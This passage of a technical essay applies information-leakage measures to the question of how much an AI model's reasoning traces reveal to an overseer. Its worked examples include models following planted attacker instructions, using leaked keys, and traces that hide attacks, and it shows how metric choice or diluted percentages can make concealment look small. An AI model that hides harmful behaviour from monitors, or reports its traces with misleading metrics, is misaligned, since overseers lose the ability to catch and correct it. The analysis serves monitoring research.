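V_g(S|Z) − V_g(S) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = I(S;Z).

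Only the difference measures leakage correctly here, because the values can be negative. In the key example, the ratio of −0.616 to −0.722 is 0.85, which would make reading look harmful.

This derivation requires infinitely many actions and unbounded losses. Alvim and colleagues say that a countable list of forecasts would be enough, but that the list must be infinite and the gains unbounded. This is because entropy changes steeply near certainty. If the table's entries for each action lie within a range of 10 points, a small change in the probability of a state can change V_g by at most 10 times as much. Entropy has no such limit, since raising the probability of a state from zero to 1 in 1,000 adds 11 bits of entropy per unit of probability, and raising it to only 1 in a million adds 21 bits per unit. An overseer with a finite list of options and finite stakes therefore can't have a gain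 table that exactly matches mutual information.

Frankel and Kamenica's *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019) gives another interpretation of mutual information for yes/no states. It considers readers who each act only if the probability of "yes" reaches their threshold r. Acting gains 1 − r if the answer is "yes" and loses r if it is "no", and not acting gains nothing. Adding up the value of a trace to all such readers, with weight 1/(r(1 − r)) on those with threshold r, gives the mutual information in nats.

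In the example of the key, only readers with thresholds between 14% and 67% gain anything from the traces, because the others take the same action whether or not the trace mentions the key. Mutual information can be seen as a weighted sum of these gains across a population of overseers, most of whom have different thresholds from any given overseer. The weights increase sharply for thresholds near 0 and 1, and their total is infinite. Weighting every threshold equally instead gives a measure based on squared error, and the total weight is then finite.

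### What the axioms settle

Alvim and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a measure of vulnerability is a non-negative, continuous and convex function of the reader's probabilities, it equals V_g for some gain function g. Conversely, every gain function whose V_g is non-negative and finite gives a continuous, convex measure.

The proof that a gain function always exists builds the actions from tangents. Let p be the probability that the model used the key, and consider the measure

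V(p) = p² + (1 − p)²,

which is the chance that two independent runs agree on whether the model used it. The graph is U-shaped, so every tangent line lies on or below it. The tangent at p = 0.2 has a height of 0.92 at p = 0 and −0.28 at p = 1. Treat these heights as the gains from one action: 0.92 if the model did not use the key and −0.28 if it did. At p = 0.2, this action earns 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68 on average, which equals V(0.2). Each tangent supplies another action in the same way, and a reader who always picks the best one earns exactly V(p). In this case the actions are forecasts scored by their squared error.

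Alvim and colleagues derive convexity from more familiar requirements. If the posterior measure is an average over traces, convexity is equivalent to saying that reading a trace never hurts on average, and also to saying that a summary of a trace is never worth more than the trace itself. An analyst who accepts averaging, continuity and either of these principles is therefore using a gain function, even if they haven't written one down.

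This is compatible with older results that single out Shannon entropy as the only acceptable measure, because those results rely on extra requirements. One is symmetry, which requires that swapping the probabilities of two states make no difference. Alvim and colleagues reject it because some bank accounts are more worth breaking into than others. Some of the requirements also rule out a combination of secrets being worth more than its parts, yet a PIN and an account number are far more useful together than separately. Both objections apply to oversight, where some hidden states matter more than others and some facts are useful only in combination.

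The theorem does not help with choosing the gain function. A gain function that rewards the overseer only for learning which sorting routine appeared first in the prompt satisfies the axioms as well as one based on the harm an accident would cause. Disputes about which measure to use become disputes about which actions are available and what is at stake, which are at least easier for people outside information theory to join.

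The theorem also does not cover every number an auditor might want to report. Suppose an auditor counts the share of runs in which the evidence makes one hidden state at least 95% likely. If 95% of runs are honest, every run passes this test before anyone reads a trace. If the traces then raise the probability of honesty to 100% in half the runs and lower it to 90% in the other half, the share falls to 50%, even though the reader is better informed. Alvim and colleagues show that thresholds like this are neither continuous nor convex. A measure based on the single most revealing trace also falls outside the theorem, because it does not average. But averaging, as Alvim and colleagues acknowledge, gives almost no weight to a very improbable output, even if it reveals the secret completely.

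### The value of information

Additive g-leakage is what decision theorists call the value of information. It is the expected payoff from acting with the information minus the expected payoff from acting without it. Frankel and Kamenica define the cost of uncertainty as the payoff lost through not knowing the true state. In the example, this cost is 2 hours per run before reading the trace and 1.64 hours afterwards, and the remaining 1.64 hours measure what the trace conceals.

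They also define the value of a single piece of news. For a trace, this is how much the reader gains, judged by the new probabilities, by switching from the action that seemed best before reading it to the one that seems best afterward. This value is never negative, so it avoids the earlier problem with entropy, where a mention of the key appeared to make the overseer worse off. The matching quantity for entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, whose average over traces is the mutual information.

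| Trace | Share of runs | Value to the overseer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the key | 12% | 0.33 hours | 0.74 bits |
| Does not mention the key | 88% | 0.36 hours | 0.02 bits |
| Average | | 0.36 hours | 0.106 bits |

Traces that mention the key contribute 83% of the mutual information but only 11% of the hours saved. This overseer benefits mostly from the ordinary-looking traces, because each one is just reassuring enough to let them skip a two-hour review. A developer who trained a model to increase mutual information might concentrate on making mentions more distinctive, which would help this overseer very little.

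Frankel and Kamenica prove that the average value of news equals the average fall in uncertainty when both are derived from the same decision problem, and they warn against mixing measures derived from different problems. They also rule out some natural measures of value, such as the distance between the old and new probabilities. No decision problem values news that way, so the average distance by which traces shift a monitor's estimate is a poor measure of the traces' value.

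A risk-neutral overseer should spend at most 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, reading each trace. A human who needs half an hour per trace would do better to escalate everything, while an automated monitor that achieves the same results at little cost would be worthwhile. Other attitudes to risk complicate this limit. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected rise in utility, the rise in the guaranteed sum that the decision-maker would accept in place of the uncertain outcome, and the highest price they would pay for the information. Within one decision problem, the first two always rank sources of information identically, and the price is sure to give the same ranking if the utility function is linear or exponential.

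A second trace can also reduce the expected loss more than the first, even if it adds less mutual information. Suppose the model uses the key either throughout a session or never, and the overseer makes one decision about the session after reading two independent traces. The best policy is to block after two mentions, escalate after one and pass after none, which reduces the expected loss to 1.22 hours. The first trace saves 0.36 hours and adds 0.106 bits, while the second saves another 0.42 hours and adds 0.086 bits. After one trace, the overseer has to choose between blocking and passing with fairly weak evidence, and the second trace often corrects that choice.

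## Rare states with large stakes: where the measures disagree

Overseers often read traces to find very rare behavior. A coding model might follow an attacker's planted instruction once in 1,000 runs, and missing that run could do far more harm than interrupting a few harmless ones. In such cases, a trace can conceal a lot according to one of the three measures (mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage) and little according to another.

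Two invented examples show how this happens. In both, the overseer either intervenes or does nothing, with these losses in arbitrary units:

| Action | Loss if the run is harmful | Loss if the run is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 0 |
| Intervene | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of harm, doing nothing loses 10,000p on average and intervening loses 100(1 − p). These losses are equal when p is 100/10,100, or 0.0099, so the overseer should intervene once the probability of harm passes about 1%. *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues, 2013) gives the general threshold as c0/(c0 + c1), where c0 is the loss from a false alarm and c1 is the loss from a miss. The threshold is 1/2 only when the two losses are equal.

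An overseer with full knowledge would lose nothing, so the share concealed, as measured by g-leakage, is the expected loss after reading the trace divided by the expected loss before reading it.

### A harmless fact and a harmful one

Suppose that a coding model starts each task from one of two equivalent templates, with equal probability. The finished code is the same either way. Independently, in one run in 1,000, the model follows an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file. The hidden state combines the two facts:

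| Hidden state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Template A, no attack | 0.4995 |
| Template B, no attack | 0.4995 |
| Template A, attack | 0.0005 |
| Template B, attack | 0.0005 |

One version of the model writes template-only traces, which always reveal the template and never the attack. Another writes attack-only traces, which do the reverse.

The template contributes 1 bit of entropy and the attack contributes 0.0114 bits, for a total of 1.0114 bits. Template-only traces leave 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about the attack, so by mutual information they conceal 1.1% of the total. Attack-only traces leave the full bit of uncertainty about the template and conceal 98.9%.

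Min-entropy leakage gives almost the same result. Without a trace, the best guess at the whole state is right 49.95% of the time. A template-only trace raises this to 99.9%, so it leaks 1 of a possible 1.00144 bits and conceals 0.14%. An attack-only trace raises it only to 50%, because the reader still has to guess the template, so it conceals 99.9%.

The ranking reverses when concealment is measured by the overseer's losses. Before reading a trace, the overseer expects to lose 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 per run, by doing nothing and 99.9 by intervening every time, so the overseer does nothing. Knowing the template doesn't change this decision or its expected loss, so template-only traces conceal all 10 units. Attack-only traces conceal nothing, because they let the overseer intervene in exactly the right runs.

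| Concealed share | Template-only traces | Attack-only traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.14% | 99.9% |
| g-leakage | 100% | 0% |

A developer who used either of the first two measures to choose between the two versions would pick the one whose traces never reveal an attack.

### A warning sign that is usually wrong

The first example depends on a harmless fact that competes with the harmful one. The measures can also disagree when the overseer only wants to know about harm.

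Suppose that a model follows planted instructions in 1 run in 125. Its traces show a warning sign, such as an unexplained change of plan, in 90% of the harmful runs and 7% of the harmless ones. These are the figures of the cancer test that Alvim and colleagues use. In 125,000 runs, they give the following counts:

| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 8,680 | 115,320 |

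As with a positive test, a warning sign raises the probability of harm from 0.8% to 9.4%. Its absence lowers the probability to 0.09%.

The entropy of the hidden state is 0.0672 bits before the trace is read. It is 0.4495 bits after a trace with a warning and 0.0101 bits after a trace without one. The average, weighted by how often each kind of trace occurs, is 0.0437 bits. The traces therefore disclose 0.0235 bits and conceal the other 0.0437 bits, or 65% of the original entropy.

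By min-entropy leakage they conceal everything, because "harmless" remains the best guess even after a warning.

Without reading the traces, the overseer expects to lose 80 per run by never intervening and 99.2 by always intervening. Reading them lets the overseer intervene only in runs with a warning. The 100 missed harmful runs then add an average of 8 per run to the loss, and the 8,680 needless interventions add 6.9. The expected loss falls from 80 to 14.9, so by g-leakage the traces conceal only 19%.

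An overseer who intervenes after every warning is right in only 93% of runs, compared with 99.2% for one who ignores the warnings. Intervening is still far better because it replaces a few serious errors with many minor ones.

### Why the overseer acts on a warning it does not believe

The single-guess reader changes its answer when the probability of harm passes 1/2, while this overseer changes its action at 0.0099. A warning raises the probability from 0.008 to 0.094, which is enough to change the overseer's action but not the single-guess reader's answer.

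In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends training a classifier on the data as given, then using its probability estimates to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. For trace monitoring, this suggests having the monitor report a probability instead of a verdict. In the example, a monitor that always reported the more likely verdict would clear all 125,000 runs, even if its probabilities were perfect.

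Alvim and colleagues make a similar point with a table of gains for treating or not treating a patient after the cancer test. In the table, treatment is better whenever the probability of cancer is above its prior of 0.8%, so a positive result changes the decision.

The trace's value to the overseer also depends heavily on how common harm was to begin with. A warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90/0.07, or 12.9, and its absence multiplies them by 0.10/0.93, or 0.108. With the same channel and the same losses, different priors give very different results:

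| Prior probability of harm | Concealed by mutual information | By min-entropy leakage | By g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8% | 65% | 100% | 19% |
| 8% | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 30% | 43% | 23% | 100% |

When harm is very rare, its probability stays below 1% even after a warning, so the overseer never intervenes. When harm is common, the overseer intervenes even without a warning. The traces therefore affect the overseer's actions only if the prior probability of harm is between about 0.08% and 8.5%. They affect the single guess only if the prior is between about 7% and 90%, so the two ranges overlap only from about 7% to 8.5%.

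The traces are most useful, relative to full knowledge, when the prior is at the action threshold. The concealed share is then 17%, the sum of the 10% of harmful runs that have no warning and the 7% of harmless runs that have one. The prior of 0.8% is close to the threshold, which is why the traces score so well on g-leakage in the original example. Weak evidence does not always score higher on g-leakage than on the other measures. In the 30% row, it scores zero on g-leakage but well above zero on both of the others.

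The measures can also rank two models differently when the prior stays the same. Suppose harm again occurs in 1 run in 125. In half of the harmful runs and none of the harmless ones, a second model's trace explicitly states that the model followed the planted instruction.

| Traces | Concealed by mutual information | By min-entropy leakage | By g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign in 90% of harmful runs and 7% of harmless ones | 65% | 100% | 19% |
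| Open admission in 50% of harmful runs and no harmless ones | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage are both higher for the open admissions, because they leave no doubt when they occur. But the admissions appear in only half of the harmful runs, so relying on them would lose this overseer 40 per run. Acting on the warning signs loses only 14.9, because they appear in most harmful runs, even though they are ambiguous. If each needless intervention meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the overseer would lose 77 per run by acting on the warning signs and would do better to rely on the admissions.

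### How the concealed remainder shrinks as harm becomes rarer

Template-only traces say nothing about the attack, so their concealed remainder depends only on the attack's probability p. By mutual information, the remainder is the entropy of the attack:

p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

For small p, the second term is about 1.44p, so the total is roughly p × (log2(1/p) + 1.44).

The min-entropy remainder is log2(1/(1 − p)), or about 1.44p. The expected loss is 10,000p when p is below the action threshold. Above it, the overseer intervenes in every run and loses 100(1 − p).

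With fixed stakes, all three remainders therefore shrink towards zero as the attack becomes rarer. Making the attack ten times rarer reduces the min-entropy remainder by a factor of about ten, and the expected loss by the same factor once p is below the threshold. It reduces the mutual information by a factor of only seven or eight at the probabilities considered here, because a rarer attack is more surprising when it occurs.

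The measures separate when rarer attacks are also more damaging. Suppose that the loss from a missed attack is 10/p, so that an attack ten times rarer does ten times the damage:

| Probability of attack | Mutual information concealed | Min-entropy concealed | Loss concealed, miss costs 10,000 | Loss concealed, miss costs 10/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 0.014 bits | 99 | 10 |
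| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 0.0014 bits | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.00014 bits | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | 0.0000014 bits | 0.01 | 10 |

As the probability of an attack falls from one in 100 to one in a million, the overseer's loss from not knowing about it, shown in the last column, stays the same. The two information measures each fall by a factor of several thousand or more.

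If stakes grew faster than 1/p, the expected loss from doing nothing would eventually exceed 100. The overseer would then intervene every time, so the concealed loss could never rise above 100. This limit exists only because the overseer has a precaution that always works and carries a loss of just 100.

Work on protecting secrets often treats sufficiently rare events as acceptable. Issa and colleagues, for example, assume that a system designer can tolerate an event that reveals the secret if it is very unlikely. An overseer can accept a rare omission for the same reason only if the damage does not grow as quickly as the probability falls.

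The balanced error rate, a common score for classifiers, is the average of the error rates in the two classes, and it gives misses more weight as harm gets rarer. Zhao and colleagues show that, when harm has probability p, it equals the expected loss if a miss has a loss of 1/(2p) and a false alarm has a loss of 1/(2(1 − p)). For the warning-sign traces it is the average of 10% and 7%, or 8.5%, however rare harm is. The score therefore doesn't vanish when harm is rare, but its weights depend only on p, not on the overseer's stakes. With harm in 1 run in 125, a miss counts 124 times as much as a false alarm, which is close to the ratio of 100 in the example. With harm in one run in a million, it would count almost a million times as much.

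### What small mutual information rules out

The available bounds give only limited support for concluding that little can be at stake when a trace carries, or conceals, very little mutual information about a harmful fact.

The square-root bound on accuracy uplift from Anwar and colleagues is very loose when harm is rare. An attack-only trace carries 0.0114 bits about the attack, or 0.0079 nats, so the bound allows an uplift of

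√(2 × 0.0079) = 0.126.

The true uplift is 0.001, because always answering "no attack" is already right 99.9% of the time. For the warning-sign traces, the bound allows an uplift of up to 0.180, but the true uplift is zero.

A similar argument limits how much the missing information could reduce the expected loss. Alvim and colleagues prove that if the gains from each action span a range of at most 1, the best expected gain can change by no more than half the total change in the reader's probabilities. The losses here span 10,000. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of

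10,000 × √(0.0079 / 2) = 629.

The true figure is 10. The overseer can always keep the loss to 100 by intervening in every run, so a limit of 629 is uninformative.

Zhao and colleagues found the tightest possible limits on the expected loss for a yes/no state with known losses. After a template-only trace, the overseer's remaining uncertainty about the attack is 0.0114 bits. With that uncertainty and the losses in the example, their formula puts the expected loss between 0.1 and 14.1. The upper limit is useful because it is not far above the true loss of 10.

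The low end of the range arises when the harmless state is the rare one. If attacks occurred in 99.9% of runs, the overseer would intervene every time and lose 100 units on the one run in 1,000 that was harmless, for an average loss of 0.1. Entropy is the same whether attacks or harmless runs make up the 0.1%. The high end arises when about 14% of traces leave the overseer exactly at the action threshold and the rest reveal whether the run is an attack.

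Calculating the upper limit also requires knowing the loss from a missed attack. If that loss were about 100,000 instead of 10,000, the same 0.0114 bits would be compatible with an expected loss of almost 100. The overseer could guarantee that without reading anything, so the entropy would not be reassuring.

More uncertainty can even accompany a smaller loss. An overseer who always puts the chance of an attack at 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty, intervenes every time and loses 50 per run. One who always puts it at 0.99% has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty but loses 99. Zhao and colleagues noticed this pattern in their bounds, where reducing entropy can raise the worst-case loss. They concluded that mutual information is the wrong criterion for choosing a classifier's inputs when some errors do more harm than others, and proposed replacing it with a cost-sensitive version of conditional entropy.

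### Diluting the percentage with harmless detail

A concealed share is a fraction of everything the analyst includes in the hidden state. Adding harmless facts that the trace always reveals makes the fraction smaller, even if the trace is no more informative about harm.

This effect can be large. Suppose that the warning-sign traces also reveal which of several equally likely templates the model used, and that the template is unrelated to harm.

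| What the hidden state includes | Concealed by mutual information | By min-entropy leakage | By g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 65% | 100% | 19% |
| Harm and one of 2 templates | 4.1% | 1.1% | 19% |
| Harm and one of 1,024 templates | 0.43% | 0.12% | 19% |

The traces conceal 0.0437 bits in every row, while the total rises from 0.0672 bits to 1.0672 and then to 10.0672. In the last row, a developer could therefore report that traces disclose more than 99% of the information about what drove a model's decisions, even though the overseer is exactly as uncertain about harm as in the first.

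Omitting harmless details from the trace has the opposite effect. If the attack-only traces hid which of 1,024 templates was used, instead of which of two, they would conceal 99.9% of the information as measured by mutual information, even though they would still reveal every attack.

The g-leakage column stays the same because the template does not affect the value of either action. Splitting "harmless" into 1,024 equally harmless states divides its probability among them without changing the total expected loss.

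Analysts who prefer mutual information can avoid dilution by defining the hidden state as harm alone. In the template example, template-only traces would then conceal 100% by all three measures, and attack-only traces would conceal nothing. Reporting the remainder in bits alongside the percentage would also help.

For this remedy, the analyst must judge which facts are harmless, and so accounts for stakes when defining the state instead of when choosing a gain function. The measures can also still disagree in other ways. The first row of the table already describes harm alone, yet its three figures are 65%, 100% and 19%.

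### Where the measures agree

All three measures give a concealed share of 0% when the trace always reveals the full hidden state. They all give 100% when the trace is independent of that state, provided that knowing the full state would have had some value.

The measures also tend to agree when the possible states are equally likely and errors are equally costly. An example is a wrong answer with two equally common possible causes, where misdiagnosing either one loses 100 and the trace is equally likely to point to the wrong cause in either case.

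| Chance that the trace points to the wrong cause | Concealed by mutual information | By min-entropy leakage | By g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 72% | 32% | 40% |

The percentages differ, but every measure ranks the more reliable traces first. The action threshold here is 1/2, so the overseer acts on the best guess. A developer diagnosing ordinary mistakes could reasonably use whichever measure is easiest to estimate, as long as they use the same one for every model they compare.

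The three measures can also agree regardless of probabilities or stakes. If someone could produce one model's traces by deleting, merging or randomly altering parts of another's, without knowing the hidden state, the altered traces can't leak more than the originals by any of the three measures. Alvim and colleagues describe this relation as an ordering of channels. They also report the converse for g-leakage, that if one channel never leaks more than another, whatever the prior and gain function, it must be an altered version of the other in this sense.

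Yasuoka and Terauchi showed that, for channels in which the hidden state completely determines the trace, Shannon entropy and vulnerability produce the same ordering when the comparison must hold under every prior. Malacaria showed that the leakier channel in this ordering is the one whose traces separate every pair of hidden states that the other's traces separate.

Template-only and attack-only traces are both of this type, but each reveals a distinction that the other does not. Neither leaks more under every prior, so the measures can disagree about which is leakier. Traces that revealed both the template and the attack would leak at least as much as either by every measure.

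If retraining a model preserves all the information in its traces and adds a reliable sign of attacks, the traces are no worse by any of the measures. But retraining may well make some facts easier to see and others harder, and then the developer has to decide which facts matter more.

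## When stakes or probabilities are unknown or disputed

To calculate g-leakage, an analyst has to state how bad each mistake would be. A developer, a regulator and an outside evaluator are unlikely to give the same figures, and a developer that scores its own models has a reason to choose figures that make them look good. One very large loss can also dominate the result. If an analyst assigns a catastrophe a loss of a billion units, the score may depend almost entirely on how well the traces reveal that catastrophe, even if its size and probability are guesses.

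Issa and colleagues object to leakage measures that assume a known objective, because a guarantee is void if any assumption behind it is false. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note in *Robustness* (2020) that a gain function fixes the reader's list of actions as well as what each action is worth, so the dispute may be about the actions too.

### Replies to the objection

The other measures also fix stakes, but implicitly. Min-entropy leakage treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, and mutual information weights each state by its rarity. Neither measure is therefore neutral, though this doesn't show that any particular set of stakes is right.

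The parties only need to agree roughly on how many times worse one error is than another. They don't need a common unit or a figure for the total damage, because multiplying all gains by the same positive number doesn't change how the traces rank.

When the stakes are unknown or disputed, an analyst can report results over a range of stakes. For example, the analyst could repeat the previous section's comparison of warning signs and open admissions over such a range, with harm again occurring in 1 run in 125 and a needless intervention causing a loss of 100.

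| Loss from a missed harmful run | Concealed by warning-sign traces | Concealed by open-admission traces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 47% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The top row, where a miss and a false alarm each lose 100, matches the result for min-entropy leakage. The warning signs are more useful whenever a miss is between about 22 and 1,150 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who put this ratio at 50 and 500 would therefore prefer the same model. Above 1,150, the overseer intervenes in every run, so neither kind of trace makes any difference.

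The same approach works for disputes about probability. With two states and two actions, as here, the concealed share depends on the prior and the stakes only through the ratio of the expected loss from never intervening to the expected loss from always intervening. Doubling the odds of harm has the same effect on this ratio as doubling the loss from a miss.

Part of the objection still holds. If estimates of the ratio run from 5 to 500, the table is not enough to determine which model conceals more. Adding more actions and hidden states means more numbers to vary, and the analyst may leave out an action that matters. If an analyst adds several kinds of harm into one total, a very large loss can still dominate it, so it seems better to report each kind separately.

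Stakes can also change after the measurement. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which is fairly harmless to reveal today but could become sensitive if researchers linked it to a disease. A quirk in a model's behaviour might likewise turn out to be an early sign of a serious problem.

### Min-capacity and the "Miracle" theorem

Some guarantees need no agreed numbers at all. A capacity is the largest leakage that a channel allows over all priors, all gain functions, or both. Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, and it has a simple formula:

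min-capacity = log2 of the sum, over all traces z, of the largest P(z | s) in that trace's column.

In the leaked key example, the largest entry is 0.40 in the column for traces that mention the key and 0.95 in the column for traces that don't. These maxima add up to 1.35, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.35, or about 0.43 bits. A uniform prior always achieves the min-capacity. If there were a 50% chance that the model used the key, reading the trace would raise the chance of guessing correctly in one try from 50% to 67.5%, a factor of 1.35.

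The "Miracle" theorem states that min-capacity also limits multiplicative g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. To prove this, take the formula for posterior g-vulnerability, V_g(S|Z), and replace each P(z | s) with the largest entry in its column. Because no gain is negative, this cannot make the result smaller. The column maximum no longer depends on s, so it can move outside the sum over hidden states, and what remains inside is the reader's best expected gain without the trace. Therefore

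V_g(S|Z) ≤ (sum of the column maxima) × V_g(S).

In the key example, no reader with non-negative gains can increase their expected gain by more than 35%. The overseer who chose between passing, escalating and blocking increased theirs by 3.6%.

The theorem fails if gains can be negative. For example, a reader may accuse the model of using the key, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline and gain 0. Without the trace, the reader declines and expects 0. With the trace, the reader accuses when it mentions the key and expects 0.04 per run, so the ratio of expected gains is infinite. Adding 1 to every gain removes the negative values and reduces the ratio to 1.04. The ceiling therefore applies only after the analyst has chosen a zero point no higher than the worst outcome, and that choice affects what a given percentage increase means.

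### The gain function that cancels the prior

Alvim and colleagues show that for any prior that gives every state a positive probability, some gain function reaches the ceiling. Under this function, the reader guesses the state, and correctly guessing state s earns an amount proportional to 1/P(s). Every guess then has the same expected gain before reading, so the prior doesn't help the reader choose.

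If the chance of key use is 20%, and a correct guess earns 1 for "used the key" and 0.25 for "did not use it", either guess has an expected gain of 0.20 without the trace. With the trace, the reader guesses "used" after a mention and "did not use" otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.08 + 0.19, or 0.27. The ratio of 0.27 to 0.20 is again 1.35.

The same construction shows how the cancer test described earlier can be useful for a decision despite zero min-entropy leakage. The test's column maxima are 0.90 and 0.93, so its capacity is log2(1.83), or 0.87 bits. If 1 person in 125 has cancer, leakage reaches that capacity when identifying a case is worth 124 times as much as identifying a healthy person.

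For a known prior, the difference between the gains with and without the trace is also limited. When the gain from each action varies by at most 1 between states, the difference is at most half the average total change in the reader's probabilities, which is the limit used earlier for rare attacks. Alvim and colleagues prove that some gain function always reaches this limit.

In the key example this ceiling is 0.112. An overseer whose losses from any one action vary by up to 12 hours can therefore save at most 1.34 hours per run by reading traces, whatever the actions are. The overseer described earlier saved 0.36 hours. The ceiling is easy to compute once the table is known, but finding the prior that gives a single guess its largest additive gain is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large tables.

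### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues reached the same formula from a different starting point. They assumed that the reader wants to guess some fact U that depends on the hidden state, possibly with some randomness, and that the analyst doesn't know which fact. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which reading the trace can raise the chance of guessing U correctly, for any such U.

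Splitting the hidden states into pieces that all have the same probability produces the fact that achieves the maximum. In the key example, "did not use the key" has a probability of 80%, so it splits into four equally likely varieties that leave the same kinds of trace. Together with "used the key", this makes five possibilities with a probability of 20% each. Reading the trace raises the chance of guessing the right one from 20% to 27%, again a factor of 1.35.

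Maximal leakage doesn't change with the prior as long as the same states remain possible. It also stays the same if the reader chooses what to guess after seeing the trace, makes several guesses, or only has to be approximately right. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) measures leakage to readers whose gain depends on the probability they gave to the true answer, with maximal leakage as a special case.

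Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can exceed it by any factor. In the key example the two are 0.43 and 0.106 bits. Suppose two states are equally likely and a trace points to the right one 60% of the time. Maximal leakage is then 0.26 bits and mutual information is 0.029 bits, a ratio of 9. If the trace is right 51% of the time, the ratio is about 99. An upper bound on maximal leakage therefore also bounds mutual information, but a small mutual information gives much weaker assurance about guessing.

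### Why a ceiling on disclosure does not reassure an overseer

Min-capacity and maximal leakage are upper bounds on what a trace discloses. A low bound is reassuring when the goal is to protect a password, but an overseer wants the trace to be informative, and a low bound can prove that it conceals something. Suppose a reader wants to name which of six equally likely categories of hint a model followed. If the traces have a min-capacity of 1 bit, they can at most double the reader's accuracy, from 1/6 to 1/3. At least 80% of the possible improvement from 1/6 to 1 remains concealed, however skilled the reader is.

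A high capacity shows only that some reader could benefit from the traces. With 1,024 templates, the template-only traces from the previous section would have a capacity of 10 bits and the attack-only traces would have 1 bit, but only the attack-only traces would help an overseer catch attacks.

For most channels, the minimum disclosure across all possible stakes is zero. In the key example, a trace never raises the probability of key use above 67%, so an overseer who acts only above 70% gains nothing from reading it, even though knowing for certain whether the key was used would be valuable.

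### Traces that are better for every overseer

Comparing two kinds of trace, A and B, can give an overseer a guarantee that a single score cannot. As the previous section noted, B is at least as useful as A for every prior and gain function exactly when someone could produce A by processing B, with no other knowledge of the hidden state. In terms of channel tables, A = BR, where R lists the probability of each A-trace given each B-trace.

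David Blackwell published an early version of this equivalence, for comparing experiments, in 1953. Researchers in quantitative information flow call the result the "Coriaceous" theorem. McIver, Morgan and colleagues proved it in full in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (2014), after earlier work had left one direction as a conjecture. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) uses Blackwell's ordering to compare what different observers can distinguish.

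One direction is easy to show, because a reader who has B can apply the processing to get A and then act as they would have with A. So they never have to do worse with B than with A, and they may do better.

For the other direction, suppose that no processing of B produces A. Each table can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate per entry. The tables that processing B can produce form a convex set, because choosing at random between two kinds of processing is also a kind of processing. A lies outside this set, so a flat boundary separates A from it. The coefficients that define the boundary, shifted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, form a gain function. Under a uniform prior, a reader with those gains does better with A than with any strategy based on B.

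McIver and colleagues ask whether a real adversary would ever have such gains. They answer partly that it is prudent to assume little about an adversary, but this is less persuasive for overseers, who know something about their own aims. They also note that in an important special case, the reader need only be guessing some property of the secret. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) justifies the ordering using only single guesses, provided that the reader may guess other facts correlated with the secret.

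An example from McIver and colleagues shows why a property can matter. Suppose a memorised answer, a leaked key and the model's own working are equally likely causes of an answer. "Elimination" traces rule out one of the two causes that did not produce the answer, chosen at random. "Style" traces are polished in two thirds of runs with a memorised answer or a leaked key and in a quarter of runs with the model's own working, and are rough otherwise.

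| What the reader does | No trace | Elimination traces | Style traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the exact cause | 33% | 50% | 47% |
| Says whether the answer was the model's own work | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Under every prior, the style traces have no more min-entropy leakage than the elimination traces. But an overseer who asks only about honest work does better with the style traces, so no one could produce them by processing the elimination traces.

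Even if one kind of trace carries at least as much mutual information as another under every prior, it can still make a single guess less accurate. Suppose a model is equally likely to have used a key or not. The first kind of trace states the truth outright in 60% of runs and reveals nothing in the rest. The second always points to one of the two states but is wrong 10% of the time. The first carries more mutual information, 0.60 bits against 0.53, and the same holds for every other prior that leaves any doubt. But a single guess is right in only 80% of runs with the first kind, compared with 90% with the second.

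*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes situations in which a decision-maker does better after a channel is replaced with an approximation that treats some hidden states as the same, even though this replacement never increases mutual information under any prior.

*Beyond Epsilon* (2026) proves that, with two hidden states and two kinds of trace, B is at least as informative as A exactly when A's posteriors, starting from even odds, lie within the range of B's. Warning signs give posterior probabilities of harm of 10% and 93%, and open admissions give 33% and 100%. Neither range contains the other, so some overseers must prefer warning signs and others open admissions, which is why the ranking changed as the stakes varied.

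The ordering also puts a floor on how much traces reveal, under a demanding condition. Suppose that, whatever the hidden state is, at least 30% of the traces prove it. Someone could process these traces into ones that reveal the state exactly 30% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing. The processed traces give every overseer exactly 30% of the value of full knowledge, so the originals conceal at most 70% of it, for any prior and any stakes. Open admissions don't meet this condition, because they never prove that a run was harmless.

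### Raw traces and their summaries

A developer might give an outside evaluator a summary of each trace instead of the full text. If the summariser sees only the trace, the summary is a processed version of it, so the full trace is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the stakes. This assumes the evaluator can make full use of the trace.

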